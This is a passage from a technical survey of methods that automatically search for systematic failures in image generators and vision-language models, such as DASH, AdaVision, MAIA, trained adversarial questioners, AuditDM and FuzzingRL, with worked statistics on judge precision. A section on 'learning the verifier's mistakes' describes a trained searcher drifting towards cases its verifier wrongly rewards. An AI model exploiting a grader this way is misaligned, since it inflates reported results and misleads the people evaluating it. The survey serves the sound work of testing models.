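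FailureAtlas found 247,430 failing prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 439,942 for the newer SDXL Turbo. The higher number doesn't mean that SDXL Turbo is worse. It failed less often at every level, so the program skipped fewer extensions and tested more than twice as many prompts:

| Level | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Thing only | 21.3% of 758 failed | 12.0% of 758 failed |
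| With one attribute | 84.1% of 134,816 failed | 72.0% of 150,170 failed |
| With two attributes | 44.0% of 303,893 failed | 37.3% of 889,487 failed |

The drop at the third level also comes from skipping combinations whose simpler versions failed. The high rates at the second level partly reflect the strict criterion, since a prompt fails if slightly more than one choice in five is wrong. Some of those wrong choices may be the VLM's mistakes.

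Metzen and colleagues also generated the minivans with Stable Diffusion 1.5. In their test with cars, CLIP recognised the requested combination of colour, background and type in about 89% of the pictures overall, and in at least 85% for every combination. Everyday attributes of cars therefore seem much easier for this generator to draw than the average attribute in FailureAtlas. Testers using less common attributes should first check whether the generator can draw them.

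## Searching large collections of real images for failures

When a classifier misclassifies a generated image of a minivan, the image itself may be flawed, so Metzen and colleagues also collected 16 matching photographs from the web. DASH, a method by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, instead starts by searching ReLAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion web images, for pictures on which a VLM reports an object that isn't there. The VLM answers questions such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?", and a "yes" counts as a failure if an object detector finds no leopard.

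Running the VLM on the whole collection is impractical because one pass for a single object would take about 16 years at ten images a second. DASH therefore needs queries that retrieve the small parts of the collection where failures are likely, and it generates these queries in two ways.

### Queries in words

In the first variant, DASH-LLM, the language model Llama-3.1-70B receives the name of an object and writes 50 captions for scenes that are often associated with the object but don't contain it. For a hummingbird, a caption might describe a bird feeder in a lush garden. The captions may not mention the object's name, any part of the name or any part of the object, so those for "firetruck" may not contain "fire" or "truck". Because the first list sometimes broke these rules or repeated captions, a second prompt has Llama check it and write 50 new ones.

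Llama writes the queries without any information about the VLM under test, so every target model gets the same ones. These queries find failures that come from common associations. For "fireboat", one caption described a water cannon spraying a crowd. It led to a cluster of 93 images, including some of police water cannons, in which the VLM PaliGemma wrongly reported a fireboat.

### Queries optimised against the target model

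The second variant, DASH-OPT, turns each of the 50 captions into a picture and adjusts the picture until the target model says "yes". The image generator is a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one denoising step. Its output depends on the starting noise and on two encodings of the caption, one from each of its text encoders. If C stands for these three inputs and q(C) for the resulting picture, DASH-OPT looks for the C that minimises

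L(C) = −log p_VLM("yes" | q(C)) − log(1 − p_det(object | q(C)))

The first term is small when the VLM assigns a high probability to the object being present, and the second is small when the detector assigns a low one. Without the second term, the optimiser could minimise the loss by producing an image of a leopard. If the VLM assigns "yes" a probability of 99% for that image and the detector detects a leopard with 90% confidence, the loss is 0.01 + 2.30 = 2.31.

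One search for "leopard" began with a caption about cracks in a rock. PaliGemma's probability of "yes" started at 4%, a loss of 3.22. It was still 6% after ten steps, but rose to 75% by step 15 and 79% at the last step, 25. The detector's score stayed at zero, so the final loss was 0.24. By then the picture contained beads, which the caption didn't mention. The program keeps the picture with the lowest loss because the probability can also fall during a search, as it did for "bathtub" (from 71% to 47% over the last five steps).

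The search runs through a generator because an optimiser that could change every pixel would probably find a pattern, invisible to a person, that makes the VLM answer "yes" to a picture of a rock. A search for similar images would then return ordinary rocks, on which the VLM answers correctly. Changing C instead keeps the picture close to what the generator can draw, so a change in the answer usually requires a visible change in the content. The optimiser has to trace the effect of C through every denoising step, so using a generator with one step, instead of the dozens in a normal diffusion model, keeps the computation manageable. Even so, one query takes about 50 seconds on an A100 graphics processor for PaliGemma, so 50 queries on each of 380 objects take about 11 days.

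### From 50 queries to clusters

Both variants then go through the same stages:

1. For each of the 50 queries, retrieve the 20 images with the highest CLIP similarity, 1,000 in total.
2. Discard every image in which the detector's confidence for the object exceeds 0.1, and every image for which the VLM says "no".
3. For each survivor, retrieve the 50 most similar images and apply the same two filters.
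4. Remove near-duplicates, since up to 30% of the collection may consist of them. DASH uses DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity, and removes images that score above 0.9.
5. Group the images that came from the same survivor, then merge groups whose average DreamSim distance is at most 0.6.

The limit of 0.1 is strict, so DASH discards some real failures on which the detector is slightly uncertain. A manual check confirmed that some pictures containing the object still pass the filter.

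For PaliGemma and "ptarmigan", a bird of cold mountain regions, DASH-LLM ended with 613 images in seven clusters. Each image that passes both filters contributes at most itself and 50 neighbours, so at least 13 of the first 1,000 images must have passed. DASH-OPT ended with 5,079 images, so at least 100 must have passed. Many of the pictures show mountains. Augustin and colleagues suspect that PaliGemma learned the word from places such as Ptarmigan Peak in Colorado, but the pictures they looked up showed other mountains.

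### What the search found

Augustin and colleagues ran DASH on PaliGemma and on two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, which use the language models Vicuna and Mistral. The 380 objects came from four image datasets. In total, DASH found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters, an average of roughly 830 images and 17 clusters for each pair of object and VLM. For two objects, the variants compare as follows:

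| Object and target model | Variant | Images | Clusters | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptarmigan, PaliGemma | DASH-LLM | 613 | 7 | 190 |
| | DASH-OPT | 5,079 | 21 | 1,556 |
| Baumkuchen, LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | DASH-LLM | 3,028 | 17 | 900 |
| | DASH-OPT | 3,428 | 40 | 844 |

Both objects have about seven times as many images as the average, so they are extreme cases. For Baumkuchen, a German layered cake, DASH-OPT found only 13% more images than DASH-LLM but more than twice as many clusters. DASH-LLM mostly found pictures with a German theme, such as festivals and traditional buildings. DASH-OPT also found 111 pictures of fountain pens and 66 of wooden kitchen utensils, which are unlikely to appear in a query about cake.

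Rare objects are the most vulnerable to these failures. Augustin and colleagues grouped objects by how often they occur in OpenImages, a labelled collection of nine million pictures. DASH found the most failure-causing images for objects with about 500 examples and far fewer for those with tens of thousands. This was true even of PaliGemma, whose training included a similar question about the same pictures. DASH-OPT had its clearest advantage on the frequent objects, where the obvious associations no longer cause errors. The detector could account for part of this pattern. If it also recognises rare objects less reliably, more pictures that do contain the object will pass the filter and count as failures.

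The failures also depend somewhat on the wording of the question. When Augustin and colleagues repeated the test with 11 other wordings, the VLMs still answered "yes" for between 69% and 84% of the images on average, depending on the model and the variant. The exception was PaliGemma, which answered "yes" for only 35% of the DASH-LLM images and 28% of the DASH-OPT ones when asked "Is [object] in the image?", a wording its developers had used in training.

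### What retrieval gains and what it misses

DASH-OPT uses the generated picture only as a query. If the VLM said "yes" because of something odd that the generator drew, it should answer "no" for similar images from the web, which then drop out. The remaining images all come from the web, although not all of them are photographs. The results for "barracouta", a fish, include harbours built in the video game Minecraft.

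The size of the collection also matters. PaliGemma answered "yes" to pictures of colourful wellington boots when asked about an apple, and to pictures of baobab trees when asked about a sausage. For 12 such failures, Augustin and colleagues looked up the most similar pictures in COCO or Objects365, a dataset of 1.7 million images. PaliGemma answered correctly on all of these pictures, so a search of the smaller datasets would probably have missed the failures.

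But retrieval is a poor way to test unusual combinations of attributes, because even five billion images don't cover them all. An image generator can easily produce a rear view of a small orange minivan in a snowy forest, but matching photographs are hard to find. With only a handful of them, a failure may never form a cluster.

CLIP limits the search further, because a picture that it places far from every query never reaches the VLM. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026) examines this problem in archives of historical photographs. For some terms, the matching photographs lie close together in CLIP's space but far from the term, so a search for the term misses all of them. Image queries may avoid this problem, since a search with one photograph from such a group would find the rest. They don't help with details that CLIP barely encodes.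 If a VLM fails only on dogs that face left, the 50 nearest neighbours of a failure will probably include dogs that face right, and the filters will keep the failures without showing what distinguishes them.

DASH also gives no error rate for its clusters. Its filters remove every picture that the VLM got right, so 1,556 failures could come from 2,000 similar pictures or from 20,000. Under the definition in the first section, a group is a systematic failure only if its error rate is high. DASH could estimate this rate by taking the 50 neighbours of each picture that passes the filters, leaving out those that the detector rejects, and calculating the share on which the VLM also fails.

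DASH works much better for objects that the VLM falsely reports than for objects it misses. Augustin and colleagues tried the reverse task, using captions of busy scenes with the object in the background. They found a few clusters, such as cellos and lamps that LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna missed, but the detector was less reliable for this task. There are also far fewer pictures with a cello than without one, so there is less to search.

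### Searching collections that already have labels

Smaller labelled datasets avoid some of these problems. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) ranks the pictures in COCO and ImageNet by how clearly they show a misleading cue. GPT-4 first proposes 32 things that often appear with an object, such as a feeder for "bird", and filters out those that a detector can't easily find, such as sunlight. The detector then scores every picture for each remaining cue. The target model answers three versions of a question about each of the highest- and lowest-scoring pictures (50 of each for ImageNet and 100 of each for COCO). SpurLens reports the cue with the largest difference in results between the two groups.

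This gives the comparison that DASH lacks. The table shows how often VLMs reported an absent object in pictures with and without the strongest cue, averaged over objects:

| Target model | COCO, with cue | COCO, without | ImageNet, with cue | ImageNet, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 13.5% | 1.8% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 6.8% | 0.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 18.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
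| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 21.8% | 2.7% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 1.4% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

Hosseini and colleagues write that cues made false reports at least 18 times more frequent on ImageNet, but the ratio for Qwen3.5, the newest of the five models, is about ten. Picking the largest of many differences also exaggerates the effect. The researchers compared the differences with a random baseline and concluded that chance doesn't explain them, but they advise against using the results to rank models.

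SpurLens also works for overlooked objects, because the labels show which pictures contain the object. GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects in COCO pictures with the strongest cue and 67.6% in pictures without it. Some of this gap may have other causes. For example, objects outside their usual surroundings may also tend to be smaller in the picture. SpurLens needs a large and varied dataset in which each cue occurs often enough to measure, and its stated aim is to produce reliable findings rather than a complete list.

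Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, use CLIP to choose questions rather than images. For a COCO image, they find the most similar other image, score objects absent from that image by how well their names match it, and ask about the best matches. For questions about objects that are present, GPT-5 takes a list of the larger objects in the scene and picks out smaller ones that would be unexpected there. A manual check of 300 questions found an error rate of 2%.

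The choice of question can greatly affect a model's score. In a preliminary test with 50 easy questions, GPT-5 had a perfect F1 score. When Li and colleagues kept the pictures but asked about less expected objects that were present, or more plausible ones that were absent, the score fell to 61%. They rule out visual difficulty as the cause because the pictures are identical, but the new objects may be harder to see than the old ones. On the 2,000 questions the program produced, GPT-5 scored 78.6% and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6%. GPT-5's score should be treated with some caution because GPT-5 also picked the unexpected objects for the questions. Every model gets the same questions, so the program, like DASH-LLM, looks for what is hard for VLMs in general rather than for the weaknesses of one target model.

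If a collection is small enough, a developer can test the model on all of it instead of searching. In the pipeline that *VisionPsy-Nano* describes, the target model answers every question in its own training data, and fixed rules or another VLM grade the answers.

Searching labelled data for failures also turns up mistakes in the labels. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 failures collected from a VLM. Only 45 were clear errors by the model. In 37 cases the stored label contradicted the picture, and the other 18 were ambiguous. This can happen even when few labels are wrong. Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 pictures and the labels are wrong on 30 others, where the model is right. The search will report 80 failures, of which 30 (38%) are labelling mistakes. This share grows as the model improves.

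## Loops that propose a failure, test it and revise

Revelio and DASH-OPT use the target model's answers to steer their searches, but Revelio is limited to 30 listed concepts and DASH-OPT to questions about one named object. Other methods leave the next proposal open, so a person, a language model or a trained questioner can create a new description, picture or question after each result. These loops can find failures that nobody listed in advance, but they also tend to repeat whatever made the model fail before, even if it was an unfair question.

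### A person and a language model refining topics

AdaVision, a tool by Gao and colleagues, relies on a person to decide which failures matter. The person starts with a topic such as "stop sign", and AdaVision uses CLIP to retrieve matching pictures from the web collection LAION-5B. The target model runs on these pictures, and the person marks a few of the results as passed, failed or off-topic. In the next round, AdaVision retrieves pictures that resemble both the topic and the failures.

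To write the new query, the program picks up to three on-topic pictures, preferring failures, and averages their embeddings with random weights. It then combines this average, qᵢ, with the embedding of the topic's name, qₜ:

q = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] · qᵢ + [sin(λα) / sin α] · qₜ

Here α is the angle between the two vectors and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The query uses only the pictures when λ = 0 and only the topic's name when λ = 1. Suppose two of the stop sign pictures the model got wrong show snow on the sign. Queries close to these pictures return more snowy signs, while queries close to the name keep the search from drifting towards snowy pictures without a sign. The person can then rename the topic "stop sign partly covered by snow" and continue the search.

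Labelling takes most of the person's time, so AdaVision trains two small classifiers after every round. One predicts whether the target model passed or failed, based on the CLIP embeddings of the picture and the model's output. The other predicts whether a picture is off-topic. The program shows likely failures first, and the person can skip the rest once the predictions seem accurate.

When a topic has produced enough failures, AdaVision uses GPT-3 to generate more topics. GPT-3 first completes templates, such as a request for conditions that make a stop sign hard to see. AdaVision then combines these completions with earlier topics, favoring those with high failure rates, in a new prompt so that GPT-3 generates similar ones. Poor suggestions do little harm because the user can ignore them.

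Gao and colleagues tested the image-based queries separately on 12 broad topics, with 100 retrieved pictures per topic and method. Once the search had found a few failures, these queries found more much faster than a search by name alone. In the user study, people found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version without its adaptive features. That version lacked the image-based queries, the suggested topics and the automatic labels, so any of the three could explain the difference. Participants had 15 to 20 minutes with each version. Of the 40 participants, 12 found at least two separate weaknesses with AdaVision, and one did with the other version.

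The weaknesses were in strong models. ViT-H/14, an ImageNet classifier, associated kitchen countertops with "microwave" and witch hats with "cauldron", even when those objects weren't in the picture. Google's Cloud Vision missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. OFA-Huge, a captioner, made mistakes about oven mitts and about musical instruments held near the mouth.

According to Gao and colleagues, the groups that people found had failure rates two to three times as high as those of the groups Domino found. The adaptive rounds favour pictures that look like earlier failures, so a topic's error rate still has to be measured on a fresh sample.

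### Agents that design their own experiments

MAIA (Rott Shaham et al., 2024) replaces the person with a VLM that writes and runs code. It can retrieve the real images that most strongly activate a part of the network, generate new images from text, and edit images. The survey *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) lists two uses for MAIA, interpreting the features inside a network and discovering failure modes.

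*AnyBottle* (2026) includes the prompt for a version of the agent MAIA that describes a single unit or concept in a network. The prompt contains instructions to run small experiments, each with one to three new pictures or edits, and to update the hypotheses after every result. The agent gives its description when it is confident, and after 25 rounds the program sends it a prompt to conclude.

MAIA's successor, SAIA, looks for visual attributes that a model relies on. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) explains that MAIA originally had to put each experiment into one function, whereas SAIA can write several blocks of code and reuse earlier results. SAIA can also use a tool to summarise what a set of pictures has in common or describe the region a unit responds to. The agent is called "self-reflective" because it checks its conclusion against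 the target model's behaviour and experiments again if the two don't match.

The following example, with invented scores, shows how an agent of this kind could revise a hypothesis. Suppose a classifier's highest-scoring pictures for "surfboard" all show a beach. The agent's first hypothesis is that the classifier relies on the beach, and it runs these experiments:

| Picture | How the agent obtains it | Score for "surfboard" |
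|---|---|---|
| Surfer with a board on a beach | generated | 0.92 |
| Surfer with a board in a garage | generated | 0.90 |
| Board alone in the garage | surfer edited out | 0.31 |
| Board alone on the beach | surfer edited out | 0.35 |
| Surfer without a board on the beach | board edited out | 0.78 |

The second score contradicts the hypothesis, because the classifier is just as confident in a garage. Both pictures contain a surfer, so the agent changes its hypothesis to "relies on a person in a wetsuit" and removes the surfer from each. Both scores drop, so the classifier may report a surfboard when there is only a surfer.

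Five pictures are too few to confirm the revised hypothesis. The editor may have changed the board while removing the surfer, or the classifier may react to a board that someone is holding upright. An agent that stops once it is confident could miss both explanations. A proper test would need many new pictures of surfers without boards, including real photographs.

### A questioner trained to cause wrong answers

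MAIA and SAIA revise their hypotheses within one investigation, but their language model stays the same. Jain and colleagues (2026) instead train the model that makes the proposals. Their loop has three parts: a questioner, which is a VLM that writes questions about a picture; the target model, whose weights stay frozen; and a verifier, another VLM. For each picture, the loop runs as follows:

1. The questioner receives the picture and writes questions about it.
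2. The target model answers them.
3. The verifier judges whether each question is valid and whether the answer is right.
4. The program computes a reward for each question.
5. An update changes the questioner's weights so that questions like the highly rewarded ones become more likely and questions like the poorly rewarded ones less likely.

The update needs only a number for each attempted question, not an example of an ideal one. The target model's answers are enough, so access to its weights isn't required.

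The reward combines several terms:

- **Wrong answer to a valid question.** This term makes the questioner look for failures. Without it, easy questions would be as good as hard ones.
- **Semantic diversity.** The reward is higher if a question differs in meaning from the others, which discourages the questioner from asking about the same weakness in different words.
- **Lexical diversity.** The reward is lower if many questions start with the same words. This prevents the questioner from settling on one template, such as "How many...".
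- **Penalty for invalid questions.** An unanswerable or badly formed question costs reward, so the questioner can't succeed by writing nonsense that the target model answers badly.

Jain and colleagues tested these terms by leaving some of them out. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open VLM, was both questioner and target model:

| Reward for wrong answers, plus | Valid questions | Failure rate | Semantic diversity | Lexical diversity | Skills covered |
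|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 89.7% | 66.7% | 59.3 | 0.16 | 105 |
| Penalty and semantic diversity | 87.2% | 56.5% | 68.5 | 0.19 | 118 |
| Both kinds of diversity, no penalty | 75.8% | 47.5% | 63.3 | 0.56 | 118 |
| All terms | 83.4% | 47.6% | 65.0 | 0.53 | 131 |

The version with the highest failure rate is the least useful because it repeats a few templates that exploit known weaknesses. Adding both diversity terms lowers the failure rate by 19 percentage points but raises the number of skills from 105 to 131. The penalty increases the share of valid questions by almost eight points and barely changes the failure rate, but about one question in six is still invalid.

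The lexical term also depends on how the program defines a template. When the program compared only the first word of each question, the questioner swapped "What" for "How" and kept the rest of the structure, so lexical diversity stayed at 0.16. Comparing the first two words, which separates "How many" from "What color", raised it to 0.53. Comparing four words lowered lexical diversity to 0.32 and the number of skills to 109.

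### Results against simpler questioners

The strongest comparison is with expert iteration, in which the questioner repeatedly learns from its own successful questions. The table shows the failure rates for questioners with three and seven billion parameters (3B and 7B), each trained against the target model in that row:

| Target model | 3B, reinforcement learning | 3B, expert iteration | 7B, reinforcement learning | 7B, expert iteration |
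|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.6% | 38.4% | 48.5% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.6% | 28.7% | 54.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.4% | 23.7% | 39.0% | 26.8% |

Reinforcement learning led to more failures than expert iteration in every pairing of questioner and target model, but fewer of its questions were valid (78% to 85%, compared with 85% to 88%). The larger questioner also found more failures than the smaller one in the same target model, so a low failure rate can mean that the questioner is weak, not that the target model is good.

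The results for diversity are mixed. Lexical diversity was between 0.44 and 0.57 with reinforcement learning and around 0.2 with expert iteration. With the 3B questioner, reinforcement learning covered 131 skills when testing Qwen2.5-VL-3B, while expert iteration covered 94. But with the 7B questioner, expert iteration covered more skills than reinforcement learning for two of the three target models (107 to 102 and 95 to 88).

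Jain and colleagues also compared their reinforcement learning method with supervised fine-tuning, where the questioner learns from example questions without any reward. Fine-tuning covered 89 skills, including 17 that reinforcement learning missed, while reinforcement learning covered 36 that fine-tuning missed. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning gave the best failure rate (50.7%), with a validity of 86.7% and a semantic diversity of 85.4. ConMe, an earlier method for writing hard questions, reached a semantic diversity of 61.8.

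Another version of the paper reports a smaller advantage. In it, the questioner trained with reinforcement learning covered 126 skills and the untrained one covered 109, with only 11 skills exclusive to the trained questioner. The untrained model can therefore already find most of the kinds of failure that the trained one finds, and the size of the improvement depends on the set-up.

### How the questions changed during training

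The failure rate stayed flat for the untrained and fine-tuned questioners because nothing they found affected their later questions. It rose during expert iteration and more steeply during reinforcement learning.

For the same picture, early questions were direct and later ones were about finer details. A typical complex question was about the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. To answer it, the target model has to find the traffic lights near the train, find the stop sign and compare their positions. The trained questioner's questions required 3.3 skills on average, compared with 3.1 for a baseline.

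The skills that exposed failures also changed during training. The target model failed on materials and textures throughout. The questioner exploited weaknesses in counting and action recognition early on, then asked about them less. Questions about cultural symbols and physical and spatial reasoning became common only later, so a developer who stopped training as soon as the failure rate looked high enough could miss those failures.

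Similarly, asking more questions per picture during training increased the number of skills the questioner covered, from 71 with one question to 131 with two and 153 with four. The failure rate fell from 49.4% to 42.8%, probably because the questioner runs out of obvious weaknesses and has to ask about subtler details.

### Disagreement between models in place of a label

AuditDM, by Liu and colleagues, also trains a VLM to cause failures, but its auditor can change the picture as well as the question. The auditor, a fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, receives a picture and can write a question, a caption from which an image generator draws a new version of the scene, or a command for an image editor. Edits give a more controlled comparison, while newly generated pictures can differ from the original in more ways and so reveal more varied weaknesses.

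AuditDM takes the correct answer from an ensemble of other VLMs from the PaliGemma2, Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL families. If the ensemble agrees on an answer and the target model gives a different one, AuditDM treats this as a failure. A judge compares the meanings of the answers, so "a couch" and "a sofa" count as the same. The signal s is 1 for disagreement and 0 for agreement.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt k with others from the same group:

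Aₖ = (sₖ − mean(s)) / (std(s) + ε)

The advantage Aₖ determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of an attempt, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the auditor makes eight attempts and two cause disagreement. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two successes each have an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six each have an advantage of about −0.6. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the auditor learns nothing from the group.

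#### When disagreement indicates a failure

The target model's disagreement with an ensemble can replace a label under two assumptions. The question must be answerable, which Liu and colleagues infer from agreement within the ensemble, and the target model must rarely be right when the whole ensemble is wrong.

The second assumption depends on how good the target model is. Suppose every question has the answer "yes" or "no", the ensemble's shared answer is wrong 5% of the time, and its errors are independent of the target model's. If the target model is wrong 10% of the time, the two disagree on 14% of questions:

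- The target model is wrong and the ensemble right: 10% × 95% = 9.5%
- The target model is right and the ensemble wrong: 90% × 5% = 4.5%

About two-thirds of the disagreements are then real failures. If the target model is wrong only 3% of the time, the same calculation gives 2.9% for real failures and 4.9% for the ensemble's mistakes, which then account for most disagreements. The method is therefore better suited to auditing a small model with stronger ones than to auditing the best model available.

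In practice, models' errors are not independent. Models that learned from similar data may give the same wrong answer, so the failure produces no disagreement. Models can also disagree when both are correct, if a question has several acceptable answers.

Liu and colleagues checked 1,000 disagreements by hand. In 81.3% of them the target model had failed, in 11.5% the question was ambiguous and both answers were acceptable, and in 7.2% the picture didn't contain the answer. These categories add up to 100%, so either the ensemble was never simply wrong in this sample or Liu and colleagues counted such cases in one of these categories.

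#### What the auditor found

To measure the effect of training, Liu and colleagues had the auditor and an untrained version each make 20,000 attempts to make PaliGemma2-3B fail. The trained auditor caused a confirmed error in 91.1% of attempts, and the untrained one in 21.4%. A better prompt is unlikely to explain the gap, because the untrained version was explicitly told to produce questions and changes that are difficult for vision models, while the trained auditor was asked for a question with no mention of difficulty.

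The 91.1% is hard to reconcile with the manual check. If only 81.3% of disagreements are real failures, even an auditor that caused disagreement every time would have a success rate of about 81%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the answers for the larger test, and people reviewed only the cases where the two differed. This process may have kept some ambiguous questions that the manual check rejected, or the two samples may have come from different settings.

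AuditDM found more than 20 types of failure. Liu and colleagues compared the PaliGemma2 models with 3 and 28 billion parameters, using new questions about unaltered pictures. The smaller model was weaker at world knowledge, reading clocks, comparing sizes, recognising actions and understanding signs. The larger model does better on most benchmarks, but it was worse at counting and at recognising colours and emotions, and it more often reported things that weren't there.

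Liu and colleagues also found small edits to irrelevant objects that changed the larger model's answer but not the smaller one's. This shows that the larger model can rely on the wrong parts of a picture, but not that it is less robust overall, because the examples were chosen to fool only the larger model. Using the failures as training data raised scores on standard benchmarks.

### Varying one question in many ways

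*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that produces many variants of a few valid inputs in the hope that one will make the program crash. It crosses 24 abilities, such as recognising colours or judging relative position, with eight ways of varying a question, for 192 combinations. For a picture of a red apple, "What color is the apple?" could become "Is the apple red or green?" or a question about which colour it is not. Other variants add a misleading assumption, combine several conditions or ask what would happen if someone removed an object. The method can also change the picture slightly, for example by mirroring it.

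Like the diversity terms in Jain and colleagues' reward, the list of combinations keeps the generator from asking only one kind of question. It also makes failures easier to interpret. If a model answers the plain question correctly but the negated one incorrectly, it probably recognised the apple's colour and failed on the negation. The variants must be chosen carefully, because mirroring a picture reverses left and right even though it leaves the number of apples unchanged.

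For a given picture and ability, the generator writes several variants of a question, and a judge scores each variant 1 if the target model answers it wrongly, 0 if it answers correctly and −1 if the question is unanswerable. The generator is then trained to prefer the highest-scoring variant to the lowest-scoring one. Because both variants concern the same picture and ability, the generator mainly learns which form of question causes errors. Over four rounds, the accuracy of the target model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, fell from 86.6% to 65.5%.

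The eight variations have some effect without training. Adding examples of them raised GPT-4o's error rate from 6.7% to 14.7% when Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the questions, but only from 7.6% to 9.6% when GPT-4o did. The trained 7B generator caused errors in 34.5% of cases. That figure calls for some caution, because Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4o was 83.9% accurate in a separate test on the generator's questions, an error rate of 16.1%.

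Developers could act on several of the failure patterns. Models sometimes changed their answer when a question said "closer to the camera" instead of "closer to you". They said "yes" too often, and their counts became much less accurate above five objects. They also failed when asked how many cars there would be if 20 were added to those in a picture. That question requires addition as well as counting, so the mistake may not come from the model's vision.

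### Learning the verifier's mistakes

Training rewards a searcher for whatever its verifier marks as a failure, whether or not the failure is real. If the verifier regularly marks a certain kind of case as a failure by mistake, training will steer the searcher towards such cases.

For example, suppose the target model reads clocks correctly 90% of the time, but the verifier is unreliable on clocks and rejects half of the answers. The target model is wrong about small objects 40% of the time, and the verifier grades those answers without error. Clock questions are then rewarded 50% of the time and small-object questions only 40% of the time. Training will shift the searcher toward clock questions, even though the target model fails more often on small objects. The reported failure rate will rise during training while the number of real failures falls.

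The safeguards in these methods address only part of this problem. The penalty for invalid questions relies on the verifier, so it doesn't help when the verifier accepts an unanswerable question. In AuditDM, an ambiguous question on which the models disagree earns the same reward as a real failure. Xu and colleagues consult GPT-4o five times and pass the question to a person if the verdicts vary or the stated confidence is low, but this misses mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently and confidently. In AdaVision, the user decides which answers are wrong, which limits how many pictures the loop can test.

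A developer can detect whether the searcher is learning to exploit the verifier by having people check samples of reported failures from early and late in training. The searcher is doing so if the reward rises while people confirm a smaller share of the failures.

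## How detectors and model judges decide that an answer is wrong

A pipeline that runs without a person needs another source of right answers, and each source makes its own kind of mistake:

| Source of the right answer | Typical mistake |
|---|---|
| Labels that people made earlier, as in Domino | The label is wrong, or the picture fits two labels |
| Rules applied to a simulated scene, as in Revelio's driving tests | The rules are too strict or too lenient in borderline cases |
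| An object detector, as in DASH | The detector misses an object that is there |
| A stronger VLM, as for the trained questioner | The VLM misreads the picture |
| Agreement among several VLMs, as in AuditDM | All of them give the same wrong answer |
| A caption, which a language model compares with the answer | The caption leaves out the detail in question |

Labels and simulator rules supply the correct answer without further analysis of the image. Detectors, VLMs and captioners must analyze the image, so their task is much the same as the target model's and they can fail for the same reasons.

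### Why good target models are harder to judge

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false reports if the target model is rarely wrong. Let e be the target model's error rate, c the catch rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge flags) and a the false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers that it flags). The judge then flags real failures at a rate of e·c and correct answers at a rate of (1 − e)·a, so the share of flagged failures that are real is

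precision = e·c / (e·c + (1 − e)·a)

Suppose the target model gives 10,000 answers and 5% are wrong. A judge that catches 90% of the errors flags 450 of the 500 wrong answers. If it also flags 5% of the 9,500 correct ones, that adds 475 false alarms. Only 450 of the 925 reports are real, a precision of about 49%. The table shows the same judge with other target models:

| Target model's error rate | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Precision |
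|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

As the target model improves, it makes fewer errors and gives more correct answers that the judge can flag by mistake. Keeping precision at 90% would require the judge to have a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% when the target model's error rate is 5%, and 0.1% when it is 1%.

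If 5% of answers are wrong and the false-alarm rate is 5%, catching every error instead of 90% of them raises precision only from 49% to 51%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% raises precision from 49% to 76%, even if the catch rate falls to 60%. A strict detector threshold like the one in DASH can therefore be worth using even though it discards some real failures.

False alarms also inflate the measured error rate. In the example, the judge flags 9.25% of the answers although only 5% are wrong. If a developer has measured c and a on answers that people checked, the true rate is

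e = (share flagged − a) / (c − a)

which gives (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 5%. This corrects the total but doesn't show which reports are real.

Searching for systematic failures makes this judge's errors less of a problem, because its precision is 95% in a group with a true error rate of 50%. But a judge's mistakes can be systematic too. A judge that often rejects correct clock readings, like the verifier in the previous section's example, makes clocks look like a serious weakness even if the target model reads them well.

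### Detectors compared with human labels

Augustin and colleagues checked the detector in DASH by looking at ten random images for each of the 380 objects. In all of these images, PaliGemma had reported the object but the detector had not found it. The object was visible in 5.2% of the images, so PaliGemma was right about those, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. For example, the researchers couldn't tell whether a chicken dish was the Thai dish "kai yang", or whether a futuristic cabin belonged to an aeroplane or a train.

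Most of the detector's mistakes came from a few objects. It didn't count trucks and vans as cars, and it missed toy mice, coloured eggs and some clearly visible taps. A cluster of vans reported as a failure for "car" could therefore be the detector's systematic failure and not the VLM's. An average error rate of 5.2% doesn't mean that every cluster is 95% reliable.

Augustin and colleagues did the same check on POPE, whose answers come from human labels for COCO. Of 4,500 questions about objects that were absent according to the labels, PaliGemma answered "yes" to 137. The object was visible in 35 of these cases (25.5%), and 31 (22.6%) were ambiguous, which leaves 71 clear failures.

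Human labels are generally more reliable than this. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images in POPE and found that 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. Wrong labels are much more common among the reported failures because PaliGemma correctly answers "no" to nearly all the other questions. The 35 mistaken reports make up a quarter of all reports, even though the false-alarm rate is about 0.8%.

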